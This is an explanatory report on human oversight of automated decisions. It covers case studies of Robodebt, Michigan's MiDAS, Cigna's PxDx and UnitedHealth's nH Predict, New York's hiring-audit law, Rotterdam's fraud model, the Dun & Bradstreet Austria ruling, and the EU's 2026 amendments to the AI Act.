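Rare errors may be harder to catch. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and others have found that people searching for something miss it more often when it seldom appears. A radiologist has much less reason to stay alert when one suggestion in 1,000 is wrong than when 12 in 40 are. Laboratory studies may therefore understate how often a reviewer at work misses a given error, even if they exaggerate the total harm from automation bias.

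Participants also know that researchers are watching. Their decisions affect no real patient or applicant, and the session ends before they get fully bored. None of these experiments reproduced the working conditions of an insurance doctor who signs off on denials within seconds, day after day.

Results from controlled tests have failed to carry over to clinical practice before. Pesapane writes that American clinics widely adopted an earlier generation of computer-aided detection for mammograms, but that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit.

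Hospitals could discover this because a missed cancer usually comes to light eventually. But the retailer will never learn how the 1,900 applicants it rejected would have performed, so it can't tell from its ordinary records how many of the software's mistakes its recruiter let through.

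## What happens to people when automated decisions go unchecked?

Errors in welfare debts and insurance refusals are easier to prove than errors in job rejections, because someone can check afterwards whether the person owed the money or needed the treatment. Official inquiries, auditors and courts have examined several automated systems that governments and insurers used to make these decisions about hundreds of thousands of people.

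### Robodebt: a year's income spread evenly

Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business. That is an average of about A$4,000 per person. The government wanted to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year.

A person's benefit depended on what she earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed her income for the whole year. When the two sets of records didn't match, the scheme used income averaging, which spreads the yearly income evenly across the fortnights. This is accurate only for people whose earnings are steady.

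Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and then receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. She correctly reports that she has no earnings while on the benefit. An automated system averages her A$26,000 in earnings over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit stops at that level of earnings, the system classifies her as ineligible for the whole period and bills her for A$6,500 that she doesn't owe.

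Before Robodebt, staff would normally have looked into the mismatch and, if necessary, asked her employer for pay records. The scheme removed most of that work and left her to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips several years old. An official who only glanced at the file would not have helped her much, because the arithmetic was correct. She needed someone to find out what she had earned each fortnight.

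A proper check would have been worth its cost even if few of the debts were wrong. If each check cost A$200 and reliably stopped a false claim of A$4,000, checking would have saved more than it cost as long as more than one debt in 20 was false.

Officials also had a chance to stop the scheme before it began. According to the Law Society Journal, the Department of Social Services said throughout January and February 2015 that the law would need to change. Scott Morrison, then the minister responsible, signed a document that mentioned this. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the proposal later put to cabinet was misleading.

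Victims of Australia's Robodebt scheme won a remedy only through the efforts of activists, journalists, politicians and legal aid lawyers, according to The Conversation. APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator, notes in its overview of the inquiry that the government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero, and that Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised. Some of the victims may have owed something, but averaging could not establish how much. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the method was inaccurate and unlawful.

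### MiDAS: a mismatch treated as fraud

The US state of Michigan automated fraud accusations. The state was short of money after the 2008 financial crisis. Unemployment had peaked at 15.3%, and the unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan (2024). In 2013 the agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $52 million.

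MiDAS compared people's benefit claims with other records, such as those from employers. If the two conflicted, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used, and could treat a failure to reply as proof of fraud. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, but a mismatch can also come from an employer's typing error or an honest mistake. Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that the state later acknowledged it had failed to have a person double-check the results and had made this worse by imposing large fines automatically.

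Michigan's automated unemployment claims system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state then reviewed the cases the computer had decided alone and found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. The system falsely accused at least 20,000 people, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). A later state review reportedly found that about 44% of the accusations were wrong in cases where staff had played some part.

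The lower figure suggests that people helped, but we can't tell how much, because cases weren't assigned to staff at random and the ones they received may have had stronger evidence. Staff still let through a very large number of false accusations. They started from a computer's finding of fraud, and the experiments on reviewers suggest that this alone would have made them less likely to question it.

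Appeals were a poor substitute for checking the automated decisions. The state auditor found that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of appeals, but also that the agency had not given people adequate notice in 2014, so some could not appeal in time.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015, and a 2017 court agreement made its reforms binding, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Claimants had sued in 2015. In October 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval 15 months later. That would be $1,000 each if divided among 20,000 people, before legal fees.

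### A doctor's signature every 1.2 seconds

In the American health insurance cases, a person did sign the disputed decisions. Insurance laws generally require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, reporting for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, found that doctors at Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 through a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

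PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", compares the treatment on a bill with the diagnoses for which Cigna covers that treatment. If they match, Cigna pays. If not, a doctor can deny the claim in a batch with hundreds or thousands of others, without opening the patient's file. At the reported average of 1.2 seconds per claim, all 300,000 denials took 100 hours of doctors' time. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month, which would have taken 20 hours at that rate. Reviewing those claims for five minutes each would have taken 5,000 hours.

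Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, according to ProPublica. Faster payment benefits patients and doctors. The 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that the doctors weren't considering individual cases, but it isn't an error rate, and many of the denials may have been correct under Cigna's policies.

Six patients sued Cigna. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California reasoned that, if the allegations were true, doctors spending 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm. He let some of the patients pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duties to them and engaged in unfair competition. Courthouse News reported that he dismissed their claims for the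 denied benefits because they had not identified which terms of their insurance plans entitled them to payment.

Three of the six plaintiffs, including the lead plaintiff, could not pursue the claims about PxDx because Cigna submitted evidence that it had not used it on their bills, and they had none to the contrary. The court has not yet decided whether Cigna broke the law in the remaining cases, because at this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

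### UnitedHealth's forecast

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, concerns its nH Predict software, a more sophisticated tool that compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates, among other things, how long she will need to stay in a nursing facility. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (2026).

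The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth Group used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care. The company's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) denies this. The company says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not refuse it, and can use the tool's forecast to plan a patient's discharge and schedule reviews. It says that only about 122 doctors can deny coverage, and that they do so without relying on the forecast.

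A doctor can make the final decision and still be under pressure to agree with the software. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, writes that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, set a target in 2023 to keep stays within 1% of the forecast, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day forecast, 1% is about five hours, though staff would have more freedom in individual cases if the target applied to the average stay. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealth that it had documented ways in which insurers' employees "may have been pressured" to follow machine-generated recommendations.

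Nobody has measured nH Predict's error rate, though critics often say it is 90%. The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't.

Better data come from the US health department's inspector general, who examined 19 insurers' decisions on nursing-facility admissions in June 2024. The insurers offered Medicare Advantage, a privately run form of the public insurance for older people. They denied 12% of requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for nursing-home medicine. For every 1,000 requests, the insurers denied 120 and later reversed about 21 of those denials. Nobody appealed about 98 of the denials, so it is unclear how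 many of those were wrong.

naviHealth handled half of all the requests. It denied 14%, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work themselves, and 97% of its appealed denials were overturned, according to AHA, the American Hospital Association. These figures are often cited in arguments about AI, but UnitedHealth told the court that coordinators had not used nH Predict for such requests since May 2023, a year before the data begin. If that is true, doctors working without the forecast made denials that rarely survived an appeal. If it is false, doctors signed off on a tool's bad recommendations. In either case, the required signature did little for these patients.

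UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, according to Senate figures quoted in testimony to the North Dakota Legislative Assembly (2025). UnitedHealth began using the nH Predict algorithm in July 2019, but it handed these decisions to naviHealth at the same time, so new staff and policies could also explain the increase.

The lawsuit is unlikely to settle it soon. Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The main remaining question is whether UnitedHealth broke its contractual promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents on the tool's purpose, staff incentives and its internal AI review board, but not the source code. The order expressly leaves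 open whether the company used nH Predict to decide coverage. Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to represent all affected customers, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### Missing, hollow and ineffective checks

The human step failed in different ways:

| System | How it worked | What happened to the human step | Known harm |
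|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Averaged yearly income | Staff stopped obtaining pay records | Unlawful debts for over 400,000 people |
| MiDAS, computer alone | Matched claims with other records | Nobody checked | At least 20,000 false accusations |
| MiDAS, with staff | The same | Staff took some part | Reportedly about 44% of accusations wrong |
| PxDx | Matched treatments with diagnoses | Doctors reportedly signed in batches | 300,000 denials in two months, share wrong unknown |
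| nH Predict | Forecast care from past patients | In dispute | Not established |

A law requiring human review might have prevented much of the harm from Robodebt if it had also required staff to obtain the pay records. Requiring human review would have added nothing at Cigna, where a doctor already had to sign. Michigan's results suggest that adding staff to a bad system can reduce errors but still leave far too many.

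These cases can't show how often automated decisions go wrong, because they became well known because of their errors, and systems that pay benefits correctly don't lead to public inquiries.

Most of the systems were also much simpler than today's AI. Robodebt's central step was division, and PxDx checks codes against a list. Cigna says PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. It is plausible that PxDx doesn't use AI, but a procedure for checking codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense.

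Robodebt is therefore not evidence that modern AI is inaccurate. A current model could read payslips and detect that someone had worked only half the year. But a model given only yearly totals would still have to guess, and a government that wanted to collect debts quickly could still tell it to. Anyone with a calculator could expose Robodebt's mistake, whereas an error in a model with billions of parameters may be much harder to find and explain.

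A European system as simple as Robodebt might fall outside the EU AI Act, because the Act's explanatory text excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR, which isn't limited to AI, could still apply.

### Does everyone deserve reasons and a hearing?

Some arguments for oversight would apply even if software made fewer mistakes than people. One is that an authority owes people its reasons, and a chance to respond, before it does them serious harm. This helps the authority find errors, since the woman with the A$6,500 bill knows when she lost her job. It also shows her respect by treating her as someone entitled to dispute its decision.

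Critics reply, with good evidence, that human decisions are biased and opaque too. In the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment, professionals who worked without AI favoured German applicants. People may also give acceptable-sounding reasons that had little to do with their decision. Software is easier to test in one respect, because a researcher can change an applicant's nationality, run the program again and compare the results, while a recruiter would remember the first application.

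This is a strong objection to preferring human decisions in general, but people are still owed reasons, whether a biased official or a biased program made the decision. A language model might write a clearer explanation than a busy caseworker, but that explanation could differ from what actually produced the decision.

The right to a hearing doesn't require a person to check every case in advance. For a small, reversible decision, a review on request may be enough. For an accusation of fraud or the end of nursing care, a review on request often comes too late, and most people never ask for one. Randall Rentsch, one of the Cigna plaintiffs, had a claim denied in February 2018 and said he didn't learn how Cigna used PxDx until he read the ProPublica article. Cigna argued that he had sued too late.

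It is less clear that a human must hear the objections. If software reviewed each objection carefully and corrected its mistakes, people who care mainly about the outcome might be satisfied. Others would still want to put their case to someone who can understand what losing a home or a job is like, however accurate the software became.

### Who takes the blame?

Another argument for human review is that someone must be answerable for a harmful decision. A law can sometimes achieve this without a reviewer by holding the organisation responsible. Michigan and Australia both paid settlements even though no official had checked the cases, but the payments came years later and from public money. A named official who expects to answer for a harmful decision has a reason to refuse to sign it, which could prevent the harm.

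Naming someone as responsible for an automated system can also protect the wrong party. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares the system's human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human takes the blame for a failure over which she had little control, and this protects the system and its makers.

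One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. Elish argues that public accounts focused on the pilots' serious mistakes and gave too little attention to how automation had left them unprepared.

The insurance cases fit her idea only partly. The patients are suing the companies, not the doctors, so the doctors' signatures have not protected the companies from lawsuits. A doctor who signs thousands of denials without opening a file also has time to refuse, unlike a pilot in a sudden emergency. The idea applies better to a care coordinator who risks discipline for departing from a forecast. An employer that controls the coordinator's targets and time should bear most of the responsibility for what she approves.

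### One fault, thousands of cases

Automation can also change how errors are distributed. Suppose an agency decides 400,000 cases. If its staff make independent mistakes in 2% of them, about 8,000 people get a wrong decision. Now suppose the agency uses software that has a 2% chance of containing a fault that makes every decision wrong, and is otherwise perfect. The average number of errors is the same, but the actual number will be either zero or 400,000.

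A fault shared across many automated decisions is more dangerous than unrelated mistakes by caseworkers, because 400,000 complaints would overwhelm an appeals office that can handle 8,000. But a shared fault is easier to repair. Once Australia's government accepted that income averaging was unlawful, it could identify the affected debts and cancel them together, which it could not have done for thousands of unrelated mistakes.

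Caseworkers can also repeat an error, for instance when their staff manual contains a wrong rule. But they apply it more slowly than software would, and one of them may notice that the results make no sense and tell a manager.

This argument supports testing a system before launch and investigating a sample of its decisions more than it supports reviewing every case. A small sample is enough to detect very common faults. If 93% of fraud findings are wrong, an investigator who properly checks three random cases has a 99.97% chance of finding at least one false accusation. If only one in 20 is wrong, she needs to check about 60 cases for a 95% chance of finding one.

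But the investigator must look at evidence the system didn't use, such as pay records, and her managers must be willing to act on what she finds. Australian officials had a warning about the law before Robodebt started, but the scheme still ran for more than four years.

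## Does documentation protect anyone?

A document can protect a person only if someone writes it, it is accurate, somebody with power or an interest in the matter reads it, and something changes as a result. Even if each step independently succeeded 70% of the time, all four would succeed only about 24% of the time. Before Robodebt began, the responsible minister signed a document mentioning that the law would need to change, and the scheme went ahead anyway.

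### New York's published audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, relies mainly on a published document. An employer that uses certain software to help decide whom to hire or promote must pay an independent auditor to check it for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results online and tell applicants about the software.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If the software advances 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. By a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 calls for a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

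In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for employers' audits and notices to applicants as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to half an hour on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 of the 391 employers checked had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 with a vacancy in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Most of the employers came from a list of those that had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants.

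The study can't show that about 95% of these employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion.

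Suppose two New York retailers license the same ranking software. One gives the software's score 40% of the weight and experience and education 30% each, so that retailer needs an audit. The other weights all three equally and doesn't need one. An applicant can't see the weights and may not know that either retailer uses the software.

*Null Compliance* lists seven possible reasons for a missing document, and they have very different legal consequences:

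| Why a searcher finds nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such software | No |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its software | Only if it is wrong |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers its software |
| It is still waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the software |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes |
| It sends applicants the notice by email or post | Not as far as the notice is concerned |
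| It posted the documents somewhere obscure | Probably, because the audit summary must be conspicuous |

The share of employers that met the duty to publish could be anywhere from about 5%, if all 267 employers with vacancies used covered software, to 100%, if only the 14 that published did. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

The audits that employers did post look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet people in the auditing business told researchers in a companion study that many hiring tools, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it.

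Employers have a reason to hide a bad result. The researchers put the maximum fine for not publishing at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.7 could help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim. The study doesn't prove that employers are hiding bad audits, but its findings are what one would expect if they were. A duty to publish may also discourage some employers from testing their software.

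A published audit can also be incomplete. The rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and a fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two careful auditors could therefore reach different results for the same tool.

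These audits do little for the applicants who are supposed to read them. The students often found nothing after clicking through 17 or more pages, and none of the 13 distinct reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. An applicant who objects to the software can ask for a different process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for instance because of a disability.

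### What the city did with the audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and is better able than an applicant to understand an audit. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in December 2025.

The department relied mainly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers comply.

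The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, some of which may involve the same company. The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies had posted the results. DLA Piper and Timko and Schmidt both give these figures, though both firms sell help with compliance and so gain from worried employers.

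The 32 companies came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified employers with published audits, so the review left out any company that had kept its audit private. The review also shows that publishing audits can be useful, because the Comptroller's staff could check the department's work against the same audits. The department had them too, but it hadn't used its own formal review procedure or consulted the city's technology office.

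The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. The lack of evidence is a weak argument, since the department had barely looked. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

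That may change. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a more aggressive commissioner, more money and staff, a new research division, and an interest in algorithmic decisions. The city's knowledge of its own software is still incomplete. City & State (2026) reports that the city relies on agencies to declare which AI tools they use.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

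In 2017 the Dutch city of Rotterdam began using a machine-learning model to score welfare recipients and help choose whom to investigate for fraud. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries for the training data, model files and code behind such systems.

*It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (The Markup, 2023) reports that only Rotterdam handed over the model file, after a year of negotiation. The reporters got the training data by luck, because officials had unknowingly left it in the source code of some charts.

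Journalists from Lighthouse and WIRED used these files to rebuild the model and examine how it scored people. They reported that the model was inaccurate and discriminated by ethnicity and gender.

However, Rotterdam had already paused the model in 2021, after government-backed auditors found that people couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data risked producing biased results. The auditors acted two years before the journalists gave the public a full account, but four years after the city started using the model.

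Rotterdam could have tested the model for bias at any time, but it told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. Keeping the files made such a test possible but did not ensure that anyone would run it. Local Law 144, despite its faults, does require covered employers to commission a bias test.

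### What does a refused customer get to know?

Impact ratios and model files concern groups of people, but someone who wants to contest being refused needs to know what happened in her own case.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she sought an explanation, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good. Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more.

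The court ruled that the GDPR entitles people in CK's position to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company can't satisfy the duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. It may be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

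If the Irish retailer had automatically rejected the applicant with the career gap, it might have told her that the software ranked her 1,200th but would have ranked her 85th without the gap. She could then have objected that the dates were wrong or that the gap had nothing to do with the job. The retailer could work out how she would have ranked without the gap only if it had kept the records of her case.

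The court also limited the use of trade secrecy. A company that wants to keep information secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria's rule that normally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret is therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

Explanations of what would have changed the result can still mislead. If either a shorter career gap or a different address would have moved the applicant into the top 100, the retailer could mention only the gap, and she could not easily tell that her address also mattered.

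An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed a stronger check, which would have given CK the formula, the value the company assigned her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not make that list a minimum requirement.

The case also took longer than most people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given a proper explanation, and the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later.

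The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require an American lender that refuses credit to give the applicant an adverse-action notice that either states the reasons or tells her she can ask for them. A 2023 circular from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, explains that the reasons must be specific and must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The reasons go to the applicant, who has the strongest interest in finding an error.

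Notices fail to protect people when the reasons they give are wrong or vague. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. The office alleged that Earnest's notices were "inaccurate and non-specific" and that its algorithm produced unequal results by using variables such as the cohort default rate, which measures how often a college's former students default on their loans.

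Earnest denied breaking the law, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025), so the settlement doesn't prove the allegations. But they illustrate an outside investigator's advantage over an applicant, who sees only one notice. An investigator can compare many notices with the model's variables and the results for different groups. The remedy for the allegedly inadequate documents included more documentation, since Earnest also agreed to maintain detailed written policies.

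Federal regulators have since withdrawn guidance and narrowed Regulation B, but the duty to give reasons remains. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025 along with 66 other guidance documents, though the National Consumer Law Center notes that the withdrawal did not dispute the content of any of them. A larger change took effect on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the rule no longer recognises disparate impact, which is discrimination shown by unequal results without proof of intent. Records may still reveal unequal results, but those results alone no longer support a claim under Regulation B.

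### Is the paperwork worth writing?

Critics object that companies write much of this paperwork for auditors and never use it to improve the product. New York's audit reports, which are mostly tables with little explanation, fit that description fairly well.

Documents also go out of date. Local Law 144 accepts an audit up to a year old, so if a vendor updates its software every month, the published ratios could describe a version about a dozen updates old. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of proposed code changes roughly tripled, and no team could rewrite a full technical description by hand after each one. Writing the description also takes time, and an engineer who spends a week on it can't use that week to test the ranking software on applicants with career gaps.

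The usual reply is that developers need much of this material anyway. To fix a fault, they have to know which data the model was trained on, which version was running and what happened in earlier tests. Rotterdam had its model, training data and user manuals years before the EU adopted the AI Act. Records like these are easier to keep current than a written description, because software can save a copy of each version automatically.

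This reply is convincing for records that help the developer, but less so for records of harm to other people. Rotterdam needed its model file to run the system. It had no comparable need to find out whether the model was unfair to women, because the women would suffer the harm. The law is therefore most useful when it requires tests that a developer has little reason to run and requires the results to be shared with someone outside the organisation. The case for long written descriptions is weaker, since the journalists learned how Rotterdam's model treated people by rebuilding it.

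It is harder to show that documentation makes systems better. None of these cases compares similar systems with and without it, and *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. This may not have helped applicants, because the law doesn't require bias audits of human recruiters.

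AI could make documentation much cheaper to write. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software they built to automate compliance with Local Law 144. They work for a company that sells audits, but they acknowledge problems with data reliability and with which groups the audits cover. Calculating an impact ratio takes one division, and automating it can't repair bad records of who applied and who advanced.

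A language model could probably draft much of a technical file from the code and test logs and redraft it after every update, which would greatly reduce the problem of stale documents. But it couldn't supply the results of a test nobody ran, or reliably explain why a team chose its training data if nobody had recorded the reason. Someone like CK would also have trouble spotting a false explanation. Regulators would have more to read, and New York's department struggled with 32 audits.

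## What did the European Union keep, and what did it relax, in 2026?

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to postpone these duties and lighten some of them. It took effect on 27 July.

The European Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025. CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules* reports that the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed its position in March 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that negotiators met on 6 May and national representatives confirmed the deal a week later. The European Parliament approved the text on 16 June, and the Council followed on 29 June. The regulation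 is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. Eight months is quick for an EU law. If the institutions had missed the August deadline, companies would have had to comply with duties that lawmakers were about to suspend.

The European Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) that the amendments were technical and left no options worth comparing. This argument is hard to accept, because Parliament and the Council later chose different options on several points.

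### Why the deadline moved

The regulation's preamble attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. Harmonised standards matter because the Act's requirements are broad. For example, Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't explain how a vendor could prove that its oversight measures work. A standard could set out a test. Without a standard, the vendor has to design its own test and can't be sure the regulator will accept it.

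The Commission asked Europe's standards organisations for these documents in 2023 and wanted them by spring 2025. By October 2026 only one had appeared, according to the European Parliament's research service. That one covers quality management, so it doesn't specify what the ranking software must log or how a recruiter should be able to override it.

Missing standards can also rule out a cheaper way to comply. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, without an outside body, if it has followed the relevant standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied standards, or substitutes adopted by the Commission, that cover all the Act's technical requirements, including documentation, logging and human oversight. The quality management standard covers a separate duty, so it doesn't meet this condition.

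The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. That is a delay of 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for products.

The extra time doesn't guarantee that more standards will be ready. The preamble calls on the Commission to have support ready in time, but the duties will start even if it doesn't. Some of that support isn't due until 2 September 2027, the Commission's deadline for publishing guidance and a template for the plan that providers must write for monitoring their products after sale. A vendor of AI hiring tools could therefore have only three months to use them before the duties start.

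### What the Commission wanted and what it got

Parliament and the Council kept more of the original Act than the Commission had proposed:

| Subject | 2024 Act | Commission's proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | Companies must take measures to ensure that staff know enough about AI | The Commission and member states encourage companies to do so | Companies must take measures to support staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level |
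| Registration of systems that escape the high-risk label | Required | Abolished | Required, with two fewer items of information |
| Start date for listed uses | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that support is ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Start date for regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after that confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

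The literacy duty has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Under the old wording, a regulator could have asked whether the Irish retailer's recruiters understood the software well enough. A short course would probably satisfy the new wording, even if some recruiters learned little from it. The retailer still has a separate duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary training, and that duty matters more for applicants.

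At least half of the savings that the Commission predicted from the AI omnibus were to come from dropping companies' AI literacy duty. Companies instead keep a weaker version of the duty, so the actual savings will probably be smaller.

The 2024 Act required vendors claiming an exemption from the high-risk label to register the product in an EU database, with a short summary of their reasons and a list of the countries where it was available. The omnibus removes the summary and the country list. Vendors must still register the product's purpose and the exemption they rely on, and national authorities can ask to see their full assessment.

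Someone who suspects that an employer's software is wrongly exempt can therefore find out which exemption the vendor claims, but not why the vendor thinks it applies. This weakens outside scrutiny, though much less than the Commission's proposal to abolish registration would have. That proposal would have saved companies very little and hidden from the public that the vendor had claimed an exemption.

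The final text sets fixed dates, the latest that the Commission's proposal allowed. Under that proposal, the hiring duties would have started in July 2027 if the Commission had confirmed that January that enough support was ready. Fixed dates rule out an early start, which was unlikely anyway with so few standards ready, but they make it easier for companies to plan.

### Which duties became lighter?

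The 2024 Act already let small and medium-sized firms complete a simplified form for their technical documentation. The omnibus extends this option to small mid-caps, the next size up. Firms that use the form must still cover everything on the Act's list of minimum contents, though in less detail, and outside assessors must accept it.

Another change could save small vendors more, because it concerns the quality management system, their largest potential cost. Until now, only the very smallest firms could use a simplified version. The omnibus extends this option to all small and medium-sized firms, unless they have partner or linked enterprises. A vendor with 50 employees could save a good deal, but nobody can estimate how much until the Commission writes guidelines on which elements firms may simplify. Lawmakers required that these guidelines not lower the level of protection.

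Under the new definition of a safety component, which affects AI inside products, a component has a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts. For example, software that sends lifts to the busiest floors would normally be excluded, while software that stops the doors from closing on someone would be included. But a component still counts if its failure would endanger people, whatever its purpose, so the change mainly clarifies which components are covered.

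The omnibus also lets the Commission limit a duty in the AI Act for products covered by another law, such as one on medical devices or toys, if that law already protects people at least as well. The duties it may limit include those on technical documentation, logs, instructions for use and human oversight. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027, and Parliament or the Council can block its decision.

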